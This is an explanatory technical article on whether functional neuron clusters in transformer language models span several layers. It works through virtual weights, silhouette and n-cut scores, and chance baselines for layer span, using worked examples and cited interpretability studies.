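# Do functional clusters of neurons in transformer language models span multiple layers?

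## Neurons, layers and what it means for a cluster to span them

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It processes the text through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). The MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They consist of neurons, with 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small and 14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B.

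That makes nearly 460,000 neurons in the Llama model, too many to study one by one, so researchers sort them into groups. Depending on the study, a group contains neurons that are strongly connected to each other, that fire on the same text, or that jointly affect the model's output. A functional cluster is a group of any of these kinds, and its layer span is the number of layers that contribute neurons to it. The span matters because researchers often describe a fact or a skill as located in one small part of a language model, and a cluster with neurons throughout the network fits that description poorly.

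### What a neuron reads, computes and writes

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A neuron has a read direction and a write direction, both vectors of that same length. In GPT-2 the neuron's computation has three steps:

1. Take the dot product of the read direction with the running vector (multiply matching entries, add up the results).
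2. Pass that number through a fixed curve that squashes most negative values to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation, one number per token.
3. Multiply the write direction by the activation and add the product to the running vector.

"Reading" and "writing" mean nothing more than this dot product and this addition.

Newer models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which have two read directions. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the activation as Swish(gate · x) × (in · x), where x is the running vector after rescaling and Swish is the squashing curve, applied only to the gate term. Suppose the gate direction stands for "a verb should come next" and the other read direction for the word "review". The neuron is then almost inactive unless the context calls for a verb, in which case its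 activation tracks how strongly "review" is present. The activation can also be negative, and the neuron then subtracts its write direction. Clustering gated neurons by the size of their activations alone can therefore group neurons that are strongly active on the same tokens but push in opposite directions.

Recent papers use this same definition, which makes them easier to compare. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines the activation as the number that multiplies the neuron's row of the output matrix, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) intervenes on that number in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

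One neuron often responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separated some of these mixtures. They split a neuron's weight vector into component directions, each tied to a small set of related words, and had a language model write texts to match each component's description. For 71 percent of the components in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the neuron activated more on the matching texts than on neutral ones, compared with 25 percent for a random baseline.

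If models spread concepts over many neurons, it makes sense to look for groups of neurons. But a neuron that helps represent five concepts arguably belongs in five clusters, and most clustering methods will put it in only one.

### The residual stream and virtual weights

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that represents the token at the start) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer adds to the sum and leaves the older terms in place, so what a neuron in layer 3 writes is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. A neuron in layer 20 can therefore read it directly, whereas in a plain stacked network without this running sum, the sixteen layers in between would have to pass it along.

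Neurons read from the stream by taking a dot product and write to it by addition, so the direct link between two neurons is a single number, called the virtual weight. It is the dot product of the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction.

- Neuron A, in layer 3, writes (2, 0, 1).
- Neuron B, in layer 20, reads (1.5, 1, −1).
- Neuron C, in layer 19, writes (2, −3, 0).

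The virtual weight from A to B is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. If A has activation 0.5 on some token, it adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the input to B's curve. The virtual weight from C to B is 2 × 1.5 + (−3) × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 0, so C has no direct effect on B, even though C is one layer below B. The formula does not include the number of layers between the neurons. A gated neuron has two virtual weights from each earlier neuron, one for each read direction.

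Real models contain strong links of this kind. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) computes the cosine between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction for all 620 million cross-layer neuron pairs in GPT-2 small. This cosine is the virtual weight divided by the lengths of the two vectors. GPT-2 small has 140,927 pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, whereas random directions would give about 14. The most closely aligned pairs, with a cosine of at least 0.5, also tend to have correlated activations on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Still, the 140,927 pairs are only about one in 4,400, and most neuron pairs are no more aligned than expected by chance.

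We should also expect some accidental links between neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. The neurons' directions in the stream therefore have to overlap, and some virtual weights (known as interference weights) are large only because of this overlap.

Several things stand between a virtual weight and a real effect:

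- **The curve.** A's contribution goes into B's curve along with everybody else's. If the total is far below zero, B stays silent whatever A does. For the same reason one can't get the effect of a chain A → B → D by multiplying two virtual weights.
- **Normalisation.** Before each MLP reads the stream, the model rescales it to a standard size, so A's contribution shrinks when the rest of the stream is large. Gemma-2-9B rescales again on the way out, and the effective write direction there is no longer the raw one in the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a one-layer transformer from Anthropic, gets fixed weights along each path because its model has no normalisation.
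- **Attention.** A works on one token's stream and B may work on another's. The link then runs through attention, whose pattern depends on the text, and the weight changes from prompt to prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues deal with the last two by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on one prompt, which makes the links linear for that prompt only.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note hosted by Columbia University's computer science department, takes the objection further. If you add a vector to the stream at some layer, every later layer may respond to it non-linearly, so the change at the top of the network is not simply the added vector. This is a fair point about the limits of virtual weights. They measure direct connections, so a claim about what a group of neurons does to the output needs an experiment on the running model.

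### Measuring activity and influence

Attribution estimates influence with little compute. Between two neurons, the estimate is the earlier neuron's activation times the virtual weight, which was 1 in the example above. For influence on the output, researchers usually multiply a neuron's activation, or the difference in its activation between two prompts, by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if the activation moved slightly. The direct test, activation patching, copies a component's activation from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original and records what changes. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains, patching takes a separate run for each component. Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376 neurons. Attribution scores them all at once, but the scores are estimates and depend heavily on the method. When Li and Subramani picked the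 top neurons for the same task with two attribution methods, only 16 percent of the neurons picked by either method were picked by both.

Ablation experiments replace a neuron's activation with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on a different input, then compare the model's behaviour before and after. Using the average keeps the neuron's typical contribution and removes only what varies with the text. Ablating any large set of neurons does some damage, so careful studies also ablate random sets of the same size for comparison. Li and Subramani, who ablate whole components rather than individual neurons, also match the mix of attention heads and MLPs in their random sets.

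Researchers often measure the size of the effect with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability in the altered one. If the intact model gives two candidates 50 percent each and the altered model gives them 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51. Identical predictions give zero. A large value means the predictions changed a lot, for better or worse.

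A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it is active on few inputs and often easier to interpret than a neuron. Researchers use features instead of neurons to get around superposition, but the sum reconstructs the activations with some error.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of the model's computation graph, including components and the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour. Li and Subramani require the circuit to be causally responsible for the behaviour. A cluster is more loosely defined as a set of neurons, with no specified connections and often no behaviour named in advance. Researchers can't validate a cluster by comparing it with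 the correct circuit because, as Tan and colleagues note, there is no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers.

### Three claims about span

Two other kinds of cluster appear in the same literature and are easy to mistake for groups of neurons. The first is a cluster of whole layers. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) compared the MLP weights of every pair of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by matching each neuron's read vector in one layer to the most similar read vector in the other. Layers 7 to 12 formed a block, about twice as similar to each other as other layers are. This means that those layers contain similar neurons, but not necessarily that any of the neurons work together. The second is a cluster of token representations. The residual stream vectors of thousands of tokens at a single layer may form clusters, for instance of numbers or of French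 words. These clusters have no layer span to measure, because their points are pieces of text all represented at the same layer.

For clusters of neurons proper, "it spans several layers" can mean three things:

- **Membership.** The cluster's neurons come from more than one layer.
- **Comparison with chance.** They come from more layers, or fewer, than a random group of the same size would.
- **Joint cause.** Members in different layers together bring about some behaviour.

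Evidence for multi-layer clusters has to be judged against all three criteria, because a cluster can easily satisfy one and fail another. Even a compact cluster with a good silhouette score (a standard measure of how well separated clusters are) may satisfy none of them.

Wang's map of GPT-2 small illustrates the differences, although this part of the work maps attention heads, which operate in parallel within a layer's attention component, rather than neurons. Wang linked heads whose write and read weights align unusually well, then ran a community-detection algorithm to find densely linked groups. It found five, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

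A community of thirty heads in eight layers does span layers in the sense that its members sit in different ones, but it would be narrower than a random set of the same size. Thirty heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would touch more than eleven layers on average. The way the graph is built also guarantees some of the spread. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't receive each other's output, so the graph links only heads in different layers, even before the algorithm looks for communities. The same holds for neurons joined by virtual weights.

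In Wang's own comparison with chance, linked heads are a median of five layers apart, against four for all pairs that could have been linked. The links therefore modestly favor longer distances, but this doesn't establish that the communities span more layers than expected by chance.

The causal evidence is much stronger. One community of thirty heads contains all five of the model's known induction heads, which let it copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang froze the thirty heads at their average values and tested the model on repeated strings of random tokens. The model lost 94.7 percent of its copying ability, against a median of 1.9 percent for five random sets that matched the community's number of heads in each layer. Freezing only the five induction heads reduced copying by 60.8 percent, so the other 25 heads also contribute. Showing that the members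 in each layer are needed would also require freezing them one layer at a time.

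## Measuring cluster quality and layer span

Clustering algorithms divide neurons into groups even when no natural groups exist. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, warned that partitioning methods return the requested number of clusters "whatever the data are like". A researcher who reports a cluster that crosses layers therefore needs to measure how clearly the cluster is separated from other neurons and whether it spans more or fewer layers than a random group would.

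### The silhouette score

Most clustering methods start from a distance between every pair of neurons. One option is to record both neurons' activations on many texts and use one minus the correlation between them as the distance. The distance is then near 0 for neurons whose activations rise and fall together, and near 1 for neurons whose activations are unrelated.

Rousseeuw's silhouette score compares how well each neuron fits its own cluster with how well it would fit the next best one:

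- a is the neuron's average distance to the other members of its own cluster.
- b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. (One works out this average for every other cluster and keeps the smallest.)
- s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A neuron with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 scores 0.75. If a and b are equal, the score is 0. A negative score means the neuron is closer, on average, to another cluster than to its own. The score of the whole clustering is the average of s over all neurons. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 indicates strong clusters, above 0.5 reasonable ones, and above 0.25 weak ones.

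Researchers usually use the average to choose the number of clusters. In Rousseeuw's example, Belgian political science students rated how different twelve countries were from each other. Two clusters gave an average of 0.28. One contained four communist countries and India, whose score of −0.04 meant that it fitted the other cluster about as well. Three clusters gave 0.33, the highest average for any number from two to twelve. Having too few clusters merges natural groups, which raises a, while having too many splits a natural group into adjacent halves, which lowers b.

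The score depends only on the distances and the grouping. Researchers can therefore score groupings that no algorithm proposed, such as one cluster per layer, and compare them with the clusters a study reports.

### Eight neurons, two layers, two functions

Suppose we have eight neurons, four in layer 5 and four in layer 20. In each layer, two neurons respond to numbers and two to French. The distance between two neurons depends only on what they have in common:

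| What the two neurons share | Distance |
|---|---|
| Function and layer | 0.2 |
| Function only | 0.4 |
| Layer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.9 |

The setup is symmetric, so every neuron has the same score. If we group the neurons by function, a number neuron in layer 5 has one other neuron in its cluster at distance 0.2 and two at 0.4, so a = 0.333. The French cluster has two neurons at 0.5 and two at 0.9, so b = 0.7. The score is (0.7 − 0.333)/0.7, or 0.524. The last column of the next table repeats the calculation with a distance of 0.45 instead of 0.4 between neurons that share only their function.

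| Grouping | a | b | Score | Score with 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By function (two clusters, both crossing layers) | 0.333 | 0.7 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| By layer (two clusters) | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.385 | 0.407 |
| By function and layer (four single-layer clusters) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.556 |

With the original distances, the best grouping has two clusters that each span both layers. With the slightly larger distance, the best grouping has four clusters, each confined to one layer. The best grouping changes at a distance of about 0.411, so an increase of just over 0.01 reverses the conclusion about span, even though the neurons respond to numbers and French exactly as before.

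A shift of that size could easily have an ordinary cause. Neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream vector, so anything peculiar to the stream at that depth affects all of them. Attention has also mixed in more of the surrounding text by layer 20 than by layer 5, so two neurons that respond to numbers, one in each layer, will not fire on exactly the same tokens.

The by-layer grouping puts number neurons together with French neurons and still scores 0.385, higher than Rousseeuw's best clustering of countries. So even a high score doesn't show that a cluster is functional. We know what each neuron responds to because we made up the example, but a researcher in a real study has only the distances and has to find out what the clusters do by some other means.

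Even checking clusters for meaning may not settle which ones are right. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) splits the activations of single neurons into clusters and notes that being able to split them does not make the clusters coherent. For 50 random neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a language model had to use examples of the activations in each cluster to tell the clusters apart. It did about equally well with every clustering method tested.

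### What else changes the score

The scores depend on the choice of distance. Doubling every distance leaves them unchanged, but adding or subtracting a constant changes them. If we subtract 0.1 from every distance in the original example, the four single-layer clusters score higher than the function clusters, 0.667 to 0.611. For this reason Rousseeuw requires distances with a meaningful zero, where 6 is twice as far as 3. Distances between neurons may not meet this requirement. Cosine similarity can give quite different distances for the same neurons depending on whether the average activation is removed first, and neither zero is obviously the right one. The treatment of negative correlations also matters. Two neurons with a correlation of −0.9 are 1.9 apart if we use one minus the correlation, and 0.1 apart if we use one minus its absolute value.

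If activations are generally larger in some layers than in others, raw Euclidean distance will place neurons from the same layer close together simply because of their scale. One remedy is to standardise each neuron's activations before clustering, as *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does for Qwen2.5 models. This removes differences in scale, but not any tendency of neurons in one layer to fire on the same texts.

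High-dimensional data push scores toward zero. Suppose a researcher records neurons on 10,000 texts, so that each neuron is a point in 10,000 dimensions. Unrelated neurons will have correlations of around 0.01 in either direction, and nearly all distances will be close to 1. If the members of a group have a correlation of 0.2 with each other and zero with everything else, then a = 0.8, b = 1 and s = 0.2, which is below even the "weak" range in the rule of thumb. Yet a correlation of 0.2 over 10,000 independent texts is about twenty standard errors from zero, so the group is certainly real. For neurons, a comparison with scrambled data is a better guide than the rule of thumb. Compressing the activations to a few dimensions before clustering can raise the score, but the score then measures how well the compressed data cluster, rather than the original activations.

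The silhouette score also tends to be higher for compact, roughly round clusters. A multi-step computation might well produce a cluster more like a chain, in which early neurons resemble middle ones and middle ones resemble late ones, but early and late neurons have little in common. The average distance within such a cluster is large, so splitting it into bands of neighboring layers could raise the score even though the whole chain carries out one task.

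Biologists have had a similar problem with single-cell data. Cells from different laboratories or donors differ for technical as well as biological reasons, and the technical differences are called batch effects. A batch is a nuisance in much the same way as a layer is here. To check whether software had removed the batch effects, many researchers treated each batch as a cluster and took a silhouette near zero to mean that the batches were well mixed. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found this use of the score in 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone and showed that it can be badly misleading. On a set of breast tissue cells, the version with the worst correction received the best score.

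The fault is partly in b, which depends only on the nearest other cluster. If a batch overlaps with one other batch, its score is close to zero, however far it is from the rest. The same could happen with layers. Min and Wang found that layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contain similar neurons. If somebody scored the layers as clusters, a neuron in layer 8 might get a score near zero because layer 9 is so similar. That wouldn't mean depth makes no difference, since layer 25 could be very far away.

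Rautenstrauch and Ohler fix this by averaging b over all other clusters instead of using only the nearest one. This suits their question, but it would not help a researcher choose between the groupings in the eight-neuron example. For the four single-layer clusters, the change raises b from 0.4 to 0.6 and the score from 0.5 to 0.667, which puts them above the function clusters, whose score stays at 0.524.

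Superposition causes a further difficulty, because a neuron that is equally close to two groups scores 0, the same as a neuron that doesn't clearly belong to any group. *Some Silhouette-Based Graphics for Clustering Interpretation* (Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman) extended the method to fuzzy clusters, in which each object can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

Finally, a single extreme point can produce an excellent average score. Rousseeuw gives the example of seven identical points and one far away. The seven score 1 each. The outlier is alone in its cluster, so a is undefined and its score is set to 0 by convention. The average is 7/8, or 0.88, even though the clustering only found one outlier. A few neurons with unusually large activations could have the same effect, so researchers should report cluster sizes alongside the average.

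### Silhouettes in research on language models

Few papers report silhouette scores for clusters of neurons in language models. Most silhouette scores in this literature are for clusters of other objects, and they don't measure whether neuron clusters span multiple layers.

The closest match to the eight-neuron example is *LASA*, a study of multilingual safety by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same queries in several languages and recorded its internal vector for each query at every layer. They then scored two groupings of these vectors, by language and by meaning. The vectors clustered mainly by language in early and late layers, and by meaning in intermediate layers. However, these are clusters of text representations rather than neurons, so they have no layer span.

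Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, come closer by finding clusters of components from different layers. They studied ESM-3, a model that reads protein sequences instead of text, and identified 149 of its 1,152 attention heads as important for recognizing repeated segments. They described each head by features such as how sharply it focuses, then grouped the heads with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster center. They used the silhouette and a second criterion to choose three clusters. The largest contains 99 heads that attend to fixed positions relative to the current one, and these are spread throughout the network. The second contains 43 heads that favor particular amino acids, and the third contains a few induction heads. Both of these clusters are concentrated in middle and later layers. The researchers used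 the silhouette only to choose the number of clusters and observed each cluster's layer span separately. The clusters also contain attention heads rather than neurons.

Other papers use the silhouette for purposes less closely related to clustering neurons. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) applies it to image patches to test whether a single neuron responds to several kinds of image. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the vectors that one network passes to another during reasoning, to test whether they have taken on distinct roles.

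Studies that cluster neurons tend to use quality measures matched to their method. Those based on connection weights often report the n-cut, while Yu and colleagues score their modules by activation modularity and balance, the quantities their algorithm maximizes. This makes it hard to compare cluster quality across studies, and a good value on any of these measures doesn't show whether the clusters span multiple layers.

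### How many layers chance predicts

Suppose a model has L layers with the same number of neurons in each, and we draw n neurons at random. The probability that one neuron misses a particular layer is 1 − 1/L, and the probability that all n miss it is (1 − 1/L)^n. The expected number of layers with at least one of the neurons is therefore

L × (1 − (1 − 1/L)^n).

For six neurons and 30 layers this comes to about 5.5, which can be compared with a real case. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched 30 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for "communities", groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. The six neurons in one community promote words starting with a vowel after "an", and all six are in different layers.

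The spread of these six neurons across six layers is unremarkable, since 59 percent of random sets of six neurons would also land in six different layers. Layer-blind clustering pools neurons from all layers without regard to where each one came from, so its clusters will cross layers by default. A cluster confined to a few layers would be surprising. Because chance predicts the span of these six neurons, the evidence that they form a unit has to come from ablation experiments.

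The formula gives a very different picture of some other communities that Shilov and colleagues present:

| What the community does | Neurons | Layers | Layers expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes vowel-initial words after "an" | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Completes HTML closing tags | 17 | 13 | 13.1 |
| Closes parentheses | 32 | 8 | 19.9 |
| Adds | 8 | 2 | 7.1 |
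| Multiplies | 42 | 4 | 22.8 |

The HTML community is as spread out as a random set, whereas the two arithmetic communities are far more concentrated. The multiplication community is in four layers, so in terms of membership it is a multi-layer cluster. Compared with chance, it is also one of the most localized groups in the table. (The comparison is rough, because these are hand-picked examples and the counts cover only the layers that the researchers selected for the causal test. A community may have further members elsewhere.)

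The average span of a collection of clusters means little unless each cluster is compared with a baseline for its size. Shilov and colleagues' communities most commonly have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. Three neurons drawn at random would span 2.9 layers on average, and nine would span 7.9. A span of three layers is therefore about what we would expect by chance for a community of three neurons, but well below that for a community of nine.

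The baseline also has to draw only from the neurons that were eligible for clustering. Many studies first discard neurons that are rarely active or have little influence, and the remaining neurons may be unevenly distributed over the layers. Each layer then has its own share p of the pool, and the expected number of layers that n random neurons span is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^n over all layers. Suppose half the pool is in three of 30 layers and the rest is spread evenly over the other 27. Six random neurons then span about 4.9 layers on average, compared with 5.5 if the whole pool were spread evenly. For the same reason, a baseline for the ESM-3 clusters should draw from the 149 selected heads and not from all 1,152.

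Selection rules can also affect span directly. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues keep the five most influential neurons in each layer, 150 in all. Each of these neurons has four possible partners in its own layer and 145 in other layers, so 2.7 percent of its possible partners share its layer. Without this rule, the share would be 3.3 percent. The difference slightly favors communities that cross layers. A rule that kept the 150 most influential neurons in the whole model could instead favor communities within a single layer, if a few layers supplied most of those neurons.

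### Discounting stray members

Simply counting the layers in a cluster gives each layer the same weight, however many of the cluster's neurons it contains. A cluster with seven neurons in layer 12 and one in layer 20 has a span of two, the same as a cluster split four and four. The problem is worse for large clusters, because almost any large cluster will include a few neurons from most layers. In a 32-layer model, a hundred randomly chosen neurons fall in about 30.7 layers on average.

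The effective number of layers corrects for this. Let p be the share of the cluster's neurons in each layer. The entropy of the shares is H = −Σ p ln p, and the effective number is e^H. For the four–four split it is exactly 2. For the seven–one split:

- H = −(0.875 × ln 0.875 + 0.125 × ln 0.125) = 0.117 + 0.260 = 0.377
- e^0.377 = 1.46

So the seven–one cluster counts as about one and a half layers. The two measures differ more for a cluster with 91 neurons in one layer and one in each of nine others, where the simple count is ten and the effective number is 1.65.

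The effective number of layers also needs a chance baseline. Random draws don't spread neurons perfectly evenly across layers, so a hundred neurons drawn at random from 32 layers have an effective number of about 27 rather than 32. The baseline is lower for smaller clusters.

An effective number of layers would be useful for results like those of Yu and colleagues, who divided all the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into five modules and plotted how many neurons each module has in each layer. A model of this size has hundreds of thousands of neurons. We would expect a module with tens of thousands of them to have some in every layer, so simply counting its layers is uninformative. The share of its neurons in each layer is informative, because chance alone would make the shares almost equal, and a clear concentration in some layers therefore needs an explanation. Yu and colleagues conclude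 that information retrieval requires only the lower layers, while math and code need deeper ones. Their plot has no chance baseline. Comparing each module's effective number with that of a random module of the same size would show how strong the concentration is.

The effective number doesn't account for the distance between layers, so a cluster split evenly between layers 3 and 4 gets the same value as one split evenly between layers 3 and 30. It also weights all neurons equally, so it would wrongly discount the one stray neuron in layer 20 if the behavior depended most on that neuron. A researcher with ablation results could weight each neuron by its measured effect before calculating the shares.

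The adjusted Rand index could be used to measure how closely a whole clustering follows the layers. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found it reliable for comparing clusters of cells with known cell types. The index is 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. In the eight-neuron example, it is −0.17 for the two function clusters and 0.36 for the four single-layer clusters. The second score is below 1 because each layer is split between two clusters.

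### What a shuffle keeps and what it breaks

Formulas for the value expected by chance assume that neurons are drawn independently, which is rarely true of real clusters. A more flexible approach is to compare the real value with values measured after repeatedly shuffling part of the data, though the result depends on which part is shuffled.

| Shuffle | What stays the same | What it breaks | What it can test |
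|---|---|---|---|
| Reassign layer labels among neurons | Cluster sizes, neurons per layer | Link between clusters and layers | Whether clusters span more or fewer layers than random groups |
| Reorder the texts separately for every neuron, then cluster again | Each neuron's layer and set of activations | All co-activation | Whether there are clusters at all |
| Reorder the texts once per layer, then cluster again | Co-activation within each layer | Co-activation between layers | Whether neurons in different layers fire together |
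| Replace each member with a random neuron from its layer | Cluster sizes and layers | The choice of neurons | Whether these particular neurons matter |

In the eight-neuron example, there are 70 ways to assign four neurons to one layer and four to the other. In 68 of them, the four number neurons are split across both layers. So 97 percent of random assignments would give the cluster a two-layer span, even though that span looked like the main result when we grouped by function.

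The final shuffle in the table can't test span. If we replace the six "an" neurons with random neurons from the same six layers, the new set also touches six layers. The shuffled span always equals the real span, whatever the original cluster. If the real cluster performs far better than these layer-matched sets, that shows only that the choice of neurons within those layers matters, not that the cluster's multi-layer structure is significant.

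Layer-matched sets are the right control for causal questions, because removing neurons from some layers may do more damage than removing them from others. Wang used them as the control for the community of thirty heads.

Reordering the texts once per layer gives all neurons in a layer the same new order, with a different order for each layer. Two neurons in layer 5 that fired together still do, but any agreement between layers 5 and 20 is gone. If the algorithm still finds clusters that span layers, coordination between the layers cannot be the reason. Such clusters may come from the algorithm itself or from neurons that fire at similar rates.

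A cluster can span more layers than one baseline predicts and fewer than another. Suppose a cluster has eight neurons in four layers. Random sets of eight neurons from 30 layers span about seven layers, so the cluster is concentrated by comparison. But if the layer-by-layer shuffle mostly produces clusters confined to one layer, the real cluster also spans more layers than we would expect without coordination between layers. "More layers than chance" is therefore unclear unless the researcher specifies the baseline.

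Clusters built on a graph of connections need their own shuffled baselines. *A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on using methods from brain research to study transformers, recommends random graphs that keep the model's architecture, the number of links, the number of links per component and the order of the layers. Otherwise, components with many links would look like a community simply because they link to everything. Shilov and colleagues address this by comparing how often two neurons appear together to how often their individual frequencies predict they would. If two neurons are each influential on 1 percent of ten million prompts, they would coincide on about 1,000 prompts by chance. If each is influential on only 0.01 percent, the expected number is 0.1, and even five joint appearances would stand out.

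A random baseline that keeps too much fixed has the same problem as layer-matched sets. For a first experiment with attention heads, *A Path Already Walked* proposes random graphs that also keep the density of links between each pair of layers. These graphs are good for testing whether there are communities beyond the general pattern of which layers connect to which. They can't show that links favor long distances, because they contain as many long links as the real graph, so the comparison would hide Wang's finding that linked heads are slightly farther apart than other pairs.

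However the data are shuffled, they should go through the same procedure as the real data. If a researcher tries ten numbers of clusters and reports the best silhouette, the baseline should also use the best of ten, because the highest of several scores is biased upward even when the data have no structure. The same applies to filters, thresholds and any rule about layers in the algorithm. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures cluster quality with the gap statistic and includes a layer term, which should also be applied to the shuffled data. Large searches also need a correction for the number of clusters they test, because about 50 of every 5,000 random clusters will be more concentrated than 99 percent of their shuffled counterparts.

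## Clusters built from connection weights

Researchers can cluster neurons by the weights that connect them, without running the network, so the clusters don't depend on a choice of texts. They developed this method in 2020 and 2021 on image classifiers, most of which are simpler than transformers because their neurons connect only to the next layer.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used this procedure:

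1. Treat every neuron as a node in a graph.
2. Draw an edge between neurons in adjacent layers. Its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them.
3. Divide the nodes into a chosen number of clusters with normalised spectral clustering.
4. Measure how well separated the clusters are with a score called the n-cut.
5. Shuffle the weights within each layer at random, repeat steps 2 to 4, and compare the n-cuts.

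Because step 2 takes absolute values, a neuron that suppresses another counts as just as closely connected to it as one that excites it.

### The n-cut, with an example

The n-cut adds up, over all clusters, the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads out of it. This share is the total strength of the edges leaving the cluster divided by the cluster's volume, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The volume is the total edge strength at each member, summed over the members, so an edge between two members counts twice. A lower n-cut is better.

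Suppose a network has three layers of two neurons each. One neuron from each layer belongs to chain A and the other to chain B. Weights are 0.9 within a chain and 0.1 between chains. Each neuron in the first and last layers has a total edge strength of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and each neuron in the middle layer, which connects to both other layers, has a total of 2.

- **Split by chain.** Each chain has a volume of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Four edges of 0.1 run between the chains, so 0.4 leaves each one. The n-cut is 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2.
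- **Split off the first layer.** The first layer has a volume of 2, and all of it leads out. The other two layers have a volume of 6, of which 2 leads out. The n-cut is 2/2 + 2/6 = 1.33.

The split by chain has a much lower n-cut than splitting off the first layer. But if we set all the weights to 0.5, so that the network has no chains, the split by "chain" has an n-cut of 1, and splitting off the first layer still gives 1.33. The grouping that crosses layers has a lower n-cut even when the weights have no structure.

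This happens because the graph has no edges within a layer. All of a single-layer cluster's connection weight leads out of it, so the cluster always contributes 1, the worst possible value. Good weight clusters therefore have to cross layers whatever the network has learned, and the fact that they do is not evidence about what it learned. The shuffle in step 5 doesn't help with this, because shuffled networks have no edges within layers either. It tests only whether the clusters are unusually well separated.

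Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for any large network, so spectral clustering approximates it. Let A be the table of edge strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge strength. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹A with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of clusters. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. Each neuron's k numbers are its coordinates, and k-means groups the resulting points.

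In the chain example, the two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.2. The first eigenvector gives all six neurons the same value. The second gives 1 to the neurons of chain A and −1 to those of chain B, so k-means recovers the chains.

### Results in image classifiers

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which later papers superseded, reports on small networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. After training, the researchers removed the smallest 90 percent of the weights, divided each network into four clusters, and compared it with 320 shuffled versions of itself. A random division into four equal clusters would have an n-cut of about 3, since three quarters of each cluster's weight would lead to other clusters.

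| Training images | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Small photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |
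| Random noise, memorized | No | 1.88 | 2.01 | All |

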